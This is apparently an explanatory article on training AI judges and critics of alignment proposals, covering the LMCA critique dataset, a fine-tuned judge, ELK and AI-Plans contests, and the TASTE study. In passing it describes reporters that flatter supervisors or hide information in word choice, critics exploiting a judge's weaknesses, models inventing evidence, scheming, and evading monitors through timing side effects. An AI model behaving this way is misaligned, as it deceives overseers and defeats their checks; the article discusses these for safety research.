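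Language models wrote about half of the 951 critiques. To find informative ones, the researchers generated many, had their best judge models rate them, and looked for those whose ratings differed between judges. They added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. The dataset therefore includes weak critiques to which a judge model gave a high rating.

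Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and five colleagues each rated some. Rating a short critique of a short text took 5 to 15 minutes. Raters could not see where a critique came from, although they could often tell from the style when a model had written it. In the larger version, more than half of the critiques have only one rater.

When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed why. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with a note explaining the change, and the dataset kept the original. Cooper also rechecked her ratings that differed most from those of the strongest judge models.

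### Seven ratings for each critique

LMCA's experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, whereas many crowd ratings of web arguments are a single score.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
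| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down the argument |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality times strength |

Under the rubric, the written guide for raters, raters should ignore several of the style cues that swayed raters elsewhere. Writing that a claim "may not hold" rather than that it "is wrong" doesn't change a critique's strength score if the reasons are the same. Appeals to authority get no credit. A bare complaint that a text doesn't justify its claims should get a strength of 0, and so should the complaint about too little detail in the four critiques of human feedback.

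Raters also have to read the text fairly literally. If the text has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one, the critique should score very low, so a critic can't earn a high rating by picking the reading that is easiest to attack.

A critique usually loses some strength if a small, obvious change to the argument would avoid it, but the rating rules make an exception for alignment techniques. A critique that points out an obvious loophole in a proposed technique should still score high, even if the technique's designers could easily close it. A high rating thus means that the technique fails as written, but a repaired version might still work.

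### An objection that fooled a model

One text in LMCA claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it could be true even if she were wrong about morality. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

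Another critique is that the second premise is not purely factual. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 rated the worthless critique 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength, and gave it a perfect score for correctness. Its reasoning correctly identified the first premise as a description of a belief, but then asserted that the belief's content "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that showing models a few examples could make them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

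The two critiques open with the same sentence and are worded with equal confidence. All three experts gave both the maximum score for centrality, because each attacks the argument's conclusion. They rated the bad critique's strength at 0.1 or lower and the good one's at 1. The objection about the cost of human feedback also has high centrality and low strength, because it would defeat the argument if it were true, but it is false.

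Pairs like this would make a demanding test for a judge of alignment critiques. The good critique about Aunt Dahlia is longer than the bad one, so an experimenter would first have to make their lengths equal. The judge could then tell them apart only by working out which premise contains the moral claim.

### Why centrality and strength belong together

Centrality is roughly the proportion by which a reader's confidence in the position should fall if the attacked claims turned out to be false. Strength is the proportion by which the critique should reduce confidence in those claims. Multiplying them gives the damage to the position:

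damage = centrality × strength.

To adapt one of the rubric's examples, suppose a proposal is safe if at least one of two independent safeguards works, and each has a 50% chance of working. The chance of safety is then 75%. A critique that proves one safeguard useless lowers that chance by a third, to 50%, so its centrality is 1/3. If the critique only halves a reader's confidence in that safeguard, its strength is 0.5 and the damage is 1/6, which lowers the chance of safety from 75% to 62.5%.

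A critique can thoroughly refute a claim without weakening the text's argument. In another of the rubric's examples, a text argues that an AI's ability to remember everything makes it potentially dangerous, and a critic replies by describing an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. This refutes the claim that such agents are always dangerous, but the text never made that claim. The critique gets a fairly high strength rating and a very low centrality rating.

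The product is also more reliable than either number alone, because raters often can't tell which claim a critique targets. For example, the earlier objection that human raters disagree with each other might have a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1 if it targets the claim that people's choices can train a reward model. If it targets the assumption that raters agree, the centrality might be 0.1 and the strength 1. The product is 0.1 either way. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they compare raters and models only on the product.

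However, the product would make a poor reward on its own. Under the rubric, a critique with one good argument among mostly wrong ones should generally get the same product as the good argument alone. A critic rewarded for the product could therefore list every objection it can think of and let the judge find the one that works. Wrong arguments do lower the correctness rating and usually the overall rating, so developers would need to include one of those ratings in the reward.

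### How far the experts agree

To estimate how much of a rating is personal opinion, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. The researchers measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings. The overall rating gets half the weight, and a score of 0 means perfect agreement.

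Before the discussion, the experts' ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, differed from the same average by 0.169. This comparison favours the experts, since their own ratings went into the average. On 209 other comparisons, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The gap between the human and the model was smaller here than in the comparison after the discussion.

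Some of the disagreement came from oversights. Cooper's first ratings of the shared critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. She rechecked most of them before seeing other people's ratings, which reduced the difference to 0.077. She could consult the judge models' ratings while rechecking, but they seemed to add little. Having experts recheck their own ratings may be an easy way to improve labels for alignment critiques.

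The disagreements that remained after discussion were harder to fix. One text proposes that the state relocate households so that every district has the same ethnic mix, and the critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts rated this critique from 0.13 to 0.70 overall because they disagreed about whether anyone who wrote the text would already have considered that objection. Raters of alignment critiques would face the same problem when a critic points out that a safety measure is expensive, since its designers may well know that.

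On the other hand, the experts agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument without first settling the question. They may not be able to when a text's whole case rests on one contested assumption, because raters must then take a side to judge a critique of that assumption. Many alignment proposals depend on such assumptions, for example about how future models will generalize.

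### Scoring a judge

A judge model reads a position and a critique, then predicts the experts' rating. The paper's main measure of its accuracy is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares critiques of the same text. If an expert gave two critiques overall ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, with rᵢ higher, the judge's loss on that pair is

- 0 if it also rates critique i higher,
- (rᵢ − rⱼ) / 2 if it rates them equally,
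- rᵢ − rⱼ if it rates critique j higher.

The loss is averaged over all pairs for each text, then over texts. Mixing up two critiques of nearly equal quality thus costs little. Here is an example with invented ratings for three critiques of human feedback:

| Critique | Expert's rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Disagreement among raters | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cost (false) | 0.0 | 0.8 |

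The judge correctly ranks persuasion above disagreement, for a loss of 0. It wrongly ranks cost above persuasion, for a loss of 0.9, and above disagreement, for a loss of 0.2. Its error is (0 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.37. Random guessing would average 0.30, so this judge is worse than chance. If it had given the cost objection 0.5 instead of 0.8, its only mistake would be ranking cost above disagreement, and its error would be about 0.07.

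The measure doesn't depend on how high the ratings are, so a judge that rated every critique between 0.8 and 0.9 would have no error if it put them in the right order. This makes the measure reasonable for picking the best of several critiques, but not for deciding whether the best one is any good. Mean squared error does depend on how high the ratings are, and by that measure only a few frontier models in 2025 did better than always guessing the dataset's average of just over 0.3.

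Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models on 856 pairs of critiques. The table gives a selection.

| Judge | Weighted pairwise ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

GPT-5 avoided a little over half of the loss that random ratings would produce. The uncertainty is about ±0.02 for most models, so the order at the top could easily change. Still, more capable models were generally better judges. Companies also train their models to please users, which could have prevented this pattern by making the models rate bad arguments too highly.

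Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. With it, the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments. Another possible reason is that the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning did some reasoning.

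### Scores in 2026

The LMCA team now reports a different measure. According to the research group Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, each score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the two sets of ratings fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Because experts' ratings contain some noise, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

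The correlation combines critiques of different texts, while the ranking error compares only critiques of the same text. The correlation is therefore more vulnerable to the shortcut mentioned earlier, because a judge could get a positive score by recognising model-written critiques and rating them all low. The shortcut affects the ranking error only where a text has both human-written and model-written critiques.

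LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example that it doesn't assign a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies of the decision-maker or predictions of its behaviour.

Claude Opus 5 had the top index score in August 2026, at 73.6. The other two tests can add at most 40 points, so the model's LMCA score must have been at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56. No model was close to the ceiling of 85. Cooper and colleagues found that index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year.

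### Training a judge on the ratings

In August 2026, the LMCA team used the experts' ratings to train a judge, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes. The researchers chose Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. LMCA contains few written explanations of the ratings, so there was little expert reasoning for the model to imitate. They therefore asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning beforehand. The model gives each digit d a probability p(d), and its rating is the average

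rating = Σ d × p(d).

Before training, the researchers checked how much accuracy the model lost by answering without reasoning. Its ranking error was 0.108, compared with 0.100 when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 more, reducing its error from 0.065 to 0.050.

Training on the average alone would have left an unwanted solution. For a mediocre critique, the model could put half its probability on 0 and half on 9, for an average of 4.5, without ever treating the critique as mediocre. The researchers instead gave it a target for every digit. If t is the expert's rating on the same scale, the target for digit d is

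q(d) = exp(−(d − t)² / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−(k − t)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the spread. Training minimizes

L = −Σ q(d) log p(d),

which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the targets. If t is 5 and σ is 1, for example, the target is about 40% for the digit 5, 24% each for 4 and 6, and 5% each for 3 and 7. A near miss costs the model much less than a large one. This suits LMCA, because the experts themselves often differ by small amounts.

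The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a new copy of the judge on each training set for three passes. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. All five judges had a lower error on their test critiques than the untrained model. They closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which reasoned at length and rated each critique three times, and they often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

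Three passes were too few. The researchers trained another judge for twelve passes on the fourth division of the data, using fewer critiques because they set some aside for validation.

| Training on the fourth division | Error, English | Error, Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 passes through 343 critiques | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 passes through 262 critiques | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

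Longer training cut the English error by more than half. That is a large gain from 262 critiques, but it comes from one division, and the other four might have improved less.

The experiment measures agreement with human ratings, and Cooper supplied nearly all of the ratings in LMCA. The judge may have learned to recognise good objections, or it may partly have learned one careful person's standards, such as how much detail a critique needs. The team could test this by comparing the trained judge's ratings with those of the other experts on the critiques they also rated. If training brought the judge closer to Cooper's ratings but not to theirs, it would be learning her preferences.

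### Worthless critiques with high ratings

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques, especially those written by models. The table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

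Before training, the judge rated worthless critiques far too highly, and it was almost three times as likely to give one a very high rating if a model had written it. It may have rated fluent, confident prose as good reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the team deliberately included some critiques that judge models overrated, so these 58 were probably more misleading than a random sample of bad critiques.

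The fall to 0% is impressive but could exaggerate the improvement. A judge that never gave any critique 0.9 would also reach 0%, and the researchers don't report how many good critiques still scored that high. The training target also spreads some probability over neighbouring digits, which slightly lowers the highest ratings. The lower error in ranking is better evidence, because reducing every rating by the same amount wouldn't change the order.

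The judge's ratings of worthless human-written critiques also fell after training, which helps rule out the simplest shortcut, that it had only learned to mark down anything that sounded like a model. But only about four human-written critiques had very high ratings before training, compared with about 17 model-written ones. A more direct test would check whether training also improved the judge's ranking of model-written critiques alone, since that improvement could not come from recognizing who wrote them.

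### Tests with new wording

The researchers gave the judge rewritten versions of the test critiques to see whether it had memorised features of the training texts. The judge kept its advantage over the untrained model and rated the rewritten versions almost the same as the originals. So the gains did not depend on exact wording, and a critic couldn't get a much better rating from this judge just by paraphrasing.

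Stable ratings after paraphrasing don't show that the judge follows the arguments. The untrained model's ratings also hardly changed, yet it had given 29% of the worthless model-written critiques 0.9 or more and was wrong about them in both wordings. A paraphrase can also preserve many cues, such as a critique's length, the order of its points, or the kind of objection that models tend to raise. The researchers note that superficial cues could survive the rewriting.

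Translating the critiques into Mandarin changes the surface much more. The translated critiques generally received ratings similar to the originals', with more noise. But on two of the five divisions, the trained judge did worse on the translations than the untrained model. The researchers suggest they stopped training too early, and the twelve-pass judge did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. However, they trained that judge on the fourth division, where three passes had already improved performance on the translations. Longer training may also fix the two failures, but this result doesn't show that it would.

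Neither test changes a critique's substance while keeping its style. An expert could do this by altering one step of a sound critique so that it fails, much as the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia differ in the premise they blame. A judge that gave the original and altered critiques the same rating would not be following the argument, even if its ratings were stable under paraphrase and translation.

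### From a judge to a critic

A few hundred expert ratings made a mid-sized model a much better judge of critiques, for a modest amount of expert time. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating 343 short critiques takes about 29 to 86 hours, not counting rechecks and discussion. Whole research proposals would take longer to rate. The results pool all topics, so they don't show how much the judge improved on AI safety, and neither the 2025 paper nor the index breaks LMCA scores down by topic. Training a judge only on philosophy and politics and then testing it on AI safety would show how well the skill transfers.

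The researchers did not train a critic or use the judge to reward one. They call doing so a natural next step but expect it to be difficult, because a model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Even rare mistakes by the judge could matter. In a test, it rated none of 58 worthless critiques at 0.9 or higher, but that result doesn't rule out a 2% error rate. At that rate, a critic that wrote 50 worthless critiques would have a 64% chance of getting at least one rated that high, assuming independent mistakes. Developers who kept only the top-rated critique could easily end up with a worthless one.

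Letting the judge reason before it answers might remove some of these errors, because a model that must immediately answer with a single digit can't work through a long argument first. Reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's error by almost a quarter. It would also make each rating slower and more expensive, which matters when training a critic takes many thousands of ratings.

Cooper and colleagues have another method for scoring new critiques. If a text has three rated critiques, they ask one model to write a fourth. A second model then rates the new critique, using the rubric and the three rated critiques as examples of weak or strong objections to that text. The team describes the ratings as "fairly accurate" but has not published a figure. It hopes to add critique-writing to the index, which currently measures only how well models judge.

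A new alignment proposal has no rated critiques, so experts would first have to write or find a few and rate them. The judge might also undervalue a flaw that none of these examples mention, as it might when given a single reference critique. Because the rubric tells raters not to mark down an objection for being well known, a critic that could see the examples might do well by rewording the best one. Developers should therefore hide the examples from the critic and check whether it finds anything the experts missed.

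Some people object to making models better at conceptual reasoning. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are safe largely because they are weak at it, and that better reasoning could turn a slightly misaligned model into one that schemes, meaning that it deliberately works against its developers while hiding its aims. Supporters of the research expect it to help safety more than it helps scheming. The objection applies less to a judge that only outputs a digit than to a general-purpose model trained with that judge's ratings, which would be a more capable critic but could also use that skill for other purposes.

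## Recorded criticism of alignment proposals

Only a small part of LMCA's early data concerned AI safety, but people have been criticizing alignment proposals in public for years. Much of the criticism is on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on its companion site for researchers, the Alignment Forum. People post plans and arguments there, others comment, and readers vote on the posts and comments. A few contests with judges or written standards have also collected criticism.

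The website AI-Plans lists alignment plans next to users' critiques of them. *AI-Plans.com*, a fundraising page for the site, reports over 180 plans and more than 110 entries to its critique contests, which experts judged without seeing the writers' names. The contests were small. *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* offered $500 in prizes for critiques that, among other things, represented the plan correctly. In another contest, participants refined more than 40 critiques into 11, and the site's founder was still looking for judges afterward (Kumar, in *Looking for judges for critiques of alignment plans*).

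In 2022, the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* asked for tasks that a language model could do for researchers, with sample inputs and outputs. One proposed task was to read an alignment proposal and list the common criticisms of it. The sample criticism of human feedback was that a sufficiently intelligent model could seize control of its reward or manipulate its raters. Another task was to predict why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, would consider an approach doomed. The first task came with only a few examples and the second with none, which is too little data to train a critic.

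### A critique that divided its judges

In December 2023, AI-Plans held a contest for critiques of published papers, including OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization. In that method, a small model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model learns from the labels. The small model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers hope the larger model will learn the intended task without copying the small model's mistakes.

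An entrant called Tetraspace objected that the larger model might learn to flatter its supervisor, reporting whether the supervisor would think a statement is true rather than whether it is true. An honest model and a flattering one give the same answer whenever the supervisor is right, so those examples can't be used to tell which kind the training has produced. The paper lists assumptions that the method needs, such as that the relevant concepts will come naturally to future AI. But flattery might come as naturally as honesty, so Tetraspace argued that the method must also assume that deception is always harder to elicit.

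A competing entry summarized the paper and praised its writing and experiments. It objected that chess was a poor test and that the models had probably seen some of the test material before, but concluded that the approach deserved more research. Most judges scored accuracy and communication separately, from 0 to 10.

| Judge | Overview: accuracy, communication | Flattery objection: accuracy, communication |
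|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | 9, 9 | no score, 5 |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | 7, 7 | 4.5, 4 |
| Anonymous researcher at a major AI lab | 4, 6 | 2, 3 |
| Nate Soares (one overall rating) | 2 | 3 |
| Average of all scores | 6.3 | 3.6 |

The overview won third place in the contest. Only Soares preferred the flattery objection, because he thought it at least addressed the deeper problem, though only a fragment of it. Segerie found the objection unclear, and the anonymous judge rejected its concepts. The anonymous judge also thought the overview was too pessimistic, because the larger model in OpenAI's experiments had not simply copied its teacher's errors.

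A reward model trained on the average scores would learn to score an objection to an assumption the method depends on lower than the overview, which does not undermine the method's main claim. The judges may still have been right that Tetraspace argued the point badly. Having them score a clearly rewritten version of the objection would show how much of the low score was due to the writing.

Experts also disagree about which flaw is the important one. Another entry criticized a plan to deploy only AI systems that people can prove safe, arguing that any such proof relies on a simplified description of the world, which a superintelligent system might exploit. Segerie gave it 8.5 for accuracy and Soares gave it 0, so the average reflects neither judge's opinion. Soares thought the real problem was that no proven statement about a highly capable AI would convince us that the AI was safe.

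### Counterexamples with a clear standard

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, ran a contest in early 2022 that defined more precisely what counts as a flaw. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows. In one example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and hack the camera so the picture stays the same. The AI's internal state might still contain the information that the diamond is gone, so researchers train a second component, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions.

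As in Tetraspace's objection, two kinds of reporter could do well in training. A "direct translator" says what the AI knows, and a "human simulator" says what a person watching the video would believe. Entrants had to find a training method that favours the direct translator. If R is the reward under a proposed method, h is the honest reporter and d is a dishonest one, then a counterexample is a plausible situation in which

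R(d) ≥ R(h).

In such a situation, training does not favor the honest reporter. Unlike most forum comments, the condition gives readers something definite to check.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or the camera falsely shows it, while the direct translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the situations that would fit the video, which makes its answers vary without making them more honest.

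Others proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, since random answers would not help much. But a reporter could then hide information for the second AI in its choice of words. Entrants responded by stripping out the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The center's next counterexample was a reporter that hides information in details nobody can observe, such as events on the dark side of the Moon.

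This exchange would make good training material because each objection addresses the latest version of the proposal. The awards also give some indication of the counterexample's strength. A proposal broken by a known or easy counterexample could get an honorable mention of $1,000. If breaking it required a substantial new assumption about the world, it could win $5,000 to $20,000. The center received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

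The submissions contain far fewer than 197 distinct lessons, however. Many entrants had similar ideas, and the center could cover about 90% of the submissions by describing the main families of proposals and their counterexamples. One counterexample, a human simulator scrambled so that nobody can recognise it, defeated several kinds of proposals. A critic could memorise it and do well on this contest without being able to invent a new counterexample.

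The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also set an unusually strict standard. It asked for methods with no known counterexample, and noted that the situations in the counterexamples might never occur in practice. A critic trained on this record would learn to show that a method could fail, which is weaker than showing that it probably will.

### What the records leave out

Few disputes about alignment end with a clear answer. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, for example, argues that the plan has several good ideas but doesn't sufficiently address some problems. It is hard to establish whether a plan does enough about a problem until someone carries out the plan, which may have changed by then.

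According to *AI-Plans.com*, a plan's author on AI-Plans can choose which critiques to address and then post a new version. This could help by recording which objections the author took seriously, though the record would have the same limits as authors' replies in peer review.

Votes are a poor substitute for knowing whether a criticism is correct. AI-Plans gives more weight to votes from trusted users, then scores each plan by adding the scores of its listed strengths and subtracting those of its listed weaknesses. A plan with one fatal flaw and several popular strengths can therefore score well. LessWrong lets readers vote on agreement separately from karma, a comment's general score, but many older comments have only karma.

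Votes and expert judgments can also differ widely. In one contest with entries on the Effective Altruism Forum, the judges gave awards to 21 entries, and 86 public entries without an award had more karma than the winner with the least karma. Some of the difference comes from when people posted and how well known they were.

A lack of criticism is even harder to interpret. A plan may have drawn no objections only because nobody had time to read it carefully. If developers labelled uncriticized plans as sound, they would train the critic to overlook the same flaws that human readers had missed.

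Other objections are often repeated. *What I learned from the criticism contest* describes a competition for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with AI safety. The contest drew hundreds of entries and dozens of new points, but most people made the same points, some dating from 2011. The post offers several explanations, including that the movement doesn't respond to its critics and that the critics don't read earlier replies. In the first case a repeated objection may be right, and in the second it probably has an answer already. Supervised fine-tuning would make a critic model more likely to repeat the objection either way, so developers should remove duplicates and pair each objection with the best reply.

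Finally, most language models have already been trained on text from LessWrong, so a model that raises the right objection to a well-known plan may be repeating the comments on it. The Prize for Alignment Research Tasks let entrants list documents that a model must not have seen, but this is difficult to enforce. Tests for memorisation can also be wrong. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* pointed out that its test had flagged a model as having memorised a paper that came out two months after the model's release. Proposals published after a model's training are a safer test, though they may still share flaws with earlier proposals.

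### Simulating the forum

In *Virtual Comments*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes fine-tuning a model on all of LessWrong's posts and comments, together with their authors' names and karma. A writer could submit a draft and get simulated replies from Yudkowsky, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano or from Branwen himself. If the model predicts an obvious objection, the writer can address it before publishing. Branwen also hopes that imitating blunt forum users would help the model avoid the flattery and vagueness of ordinary chatbots.

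The model would write a comment and then predict its karma, so that the software could discard comments with low predicted karma. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, tried a related approach by asking a model that had not been trained as an assistant to write comments with high karma or agreement. He showed Branwen the results, which revealed a problem.

Popular comments on LessWrong often include strong evidence, such as a personal experience or a citation, so the model made up evidence when asked for a popular comment. In Branwen's example, a simulated version of him responds to a new idea by claiming to have tried it over a hundred times without success.

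The problem follows from how conditioning works:

P(comment | high karma) ∝ P(high karma | comment) × P(comment).

Asking a model for a high-karma comment makes each possible comment more likely in proportion to its chance of being popular. Invented evidence raises that chance if readers would believe it. Generating comments first and then filtering them by predicted karma doesn't solve this, because predicted karma is also higher for comments that would be popular if true. The models trained on Reddit votes had a similar weakness.

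Branwen suggests looking for a way to limit the comments to reasoning, general knowledge and references to published comments, though he isn't sure how to do it. This limit would exclude fewer useful comments on alignment proposals than on most subjects, since many objections to these proposals are pure reasoning. The ELK counterexamples, for instance, cite no experiments. But a model can make false claims about what a proposal contains, so someone would still need to check each comment against the proposal.

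Simulating particular people has a further drawback. A model can predict that Yudkowsky would call an approach doomed and still not identify what is wrong with it. Even if it reproduces his usual reasons, they may not apply to the new proposal.

### Choosing between research proposals

A critic should at least be able to tell a good proposal from a bad one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with AI safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. The proposals are all for empirical research, for example on whether an AI could evade its monitors more easily by observing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

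Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to research questions, which Baig and colleagues had mostly derived from human-written proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart.

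They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Often nobody else had rated both proposals in a pair, so for each proposal they randomly picked the score of one of two researchers who had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion. They then checked whether the proposal the first researcher preferred also had the higher of these scores. When another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

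The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear ten times. The test can't reliably rank the models. They were all released by August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

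Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, with an accuracy of 69%. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to, which likely explains the low accuracy. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

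### What discussion changed

The researchers' own agreement was surprisingly low at first. The table shows how often they and people outside their discussion preferred the same proposal when comparing proposals that answered the same question.

| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion therefore didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when the researchers were strongly confident, which they were for fewer than a fifth of the preferences. Discussion may have helped them recognise which of their judgments were reliable. But the strong-confidence figures come from only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so some of the increase in agreement could be chance.

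Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model classify the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Other disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%), or because both researchers found the text confusing (6%).

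Written criticism used for training may include false objections based on misreadings, and a forum comment may never get a reply that corrects it. In the TASTE discussions, two people had read the same proposal and could correct each other immediately. Their conversations and written comments might be more useful for training a critic than the 92 labels. If a researcher dropped an objection during the discussion and raised the score, developers would have an example of a false objection and its correction.

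TASTE only tests whether a model can choose between proposals. A model could pick the right one because its topic was more important, without finding any flaw in the other. Models shown some of the researchers' earlier preferences often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A critic trained on a few people's comments could rely on similar rules.

Readers of the forum version of *TASTE* also questioned the comparison with people. One reader argued that the study doesn't show that models are worse than individual researchers, because only the researchers could talk to each other. The team agreed that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models had no web search. People and models might both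 do better with more time and information.

### Is judging alignment work easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, argued in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. If so, AI systems could do the research and people could check it. On the forum, Leike added that if evaluation weren't easier, even human researchers couldn't convince anyone that their good proposals were worth using.

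Leike thought that unaided people probably could not reject every bad proposal, but he was more optimistic about people working with AI critics. He also pointed out that the real danger is wrongly accepting bad proposals, since wrongly rejecting good ones does little harm when an AI can always write more. Suppose 10 of 10,000 AI-written proposals are sound. A reviewer who approves only one of the 10 has still found a sound proposal. But if the same reviewer approves 1% of the unsound ones, about 100 of those also get through.

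One commenter generalized the worry with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents look like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. Then only one in 2¹⁰⁰ is correct, and selecting for documents that look even more promising doesn't help. Another commenter replied that this argument would apply just as well to proposals written by people, because counting possible documents ignores how an author arrives at one, and most human authors are at least trying to be right. The second commenter agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but argued that good work soon becomes the easier way to pass in a long review with well-informed critics.

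The two sides also disagreed about cryptography. One commenter held that recognising a good cipher or an attack is easier than inventing one. A sceptic replied that people had probably spent far more effort learning to recognise a good cipher, by discovering possible attacks, than designing the widely used cipher AES. Even so, nobody knows how to prove AES secure.

Both points can be true. Confirming a flaw that somebody has found may be fairly easy, even if confirming that a proposal has no flaws may be extremely hard. People could then reward a critic for finding flaws they couldn't have found themselves, but they should be much more careful about trusting a proposal because the critic found nothing.

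Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating alignment research depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to improve a number, which is easy to check. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of testing hypotheses with experiments or checking mathematics. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual work, like philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to test and improve ways of evaluating the rest, including AI assistance for human reviewers.

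TASTE complicates this a little, because its proposals are for empirical work and the researchers still disagreed about them. Experiments can settle a question, but readers of a proposal have to guess the results. Cooper and colleagues collected critiques of conceptual arguments, and experts often agreed on how good the critiques were. Judging a specific objection may be easier than judging a whole proposal, even when the subject is more abstract.

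Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about human judgment. They focus on tasks without a clear standard of success, on which people make systematic mistakes. For example, physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Scientists usually correct such errors when later work exposes them, but with a dangerous AI, the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

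### From human proposals to AI-written ones

The forum record consists mostly of people criticizing other people's ideas, but future critics will also have to examine proposals written by AI. Some of what they learn from the record should carry over, because a counterexample to an ELK method works no matter who proposed the method, and AI systems learn many of their ideas from human research.

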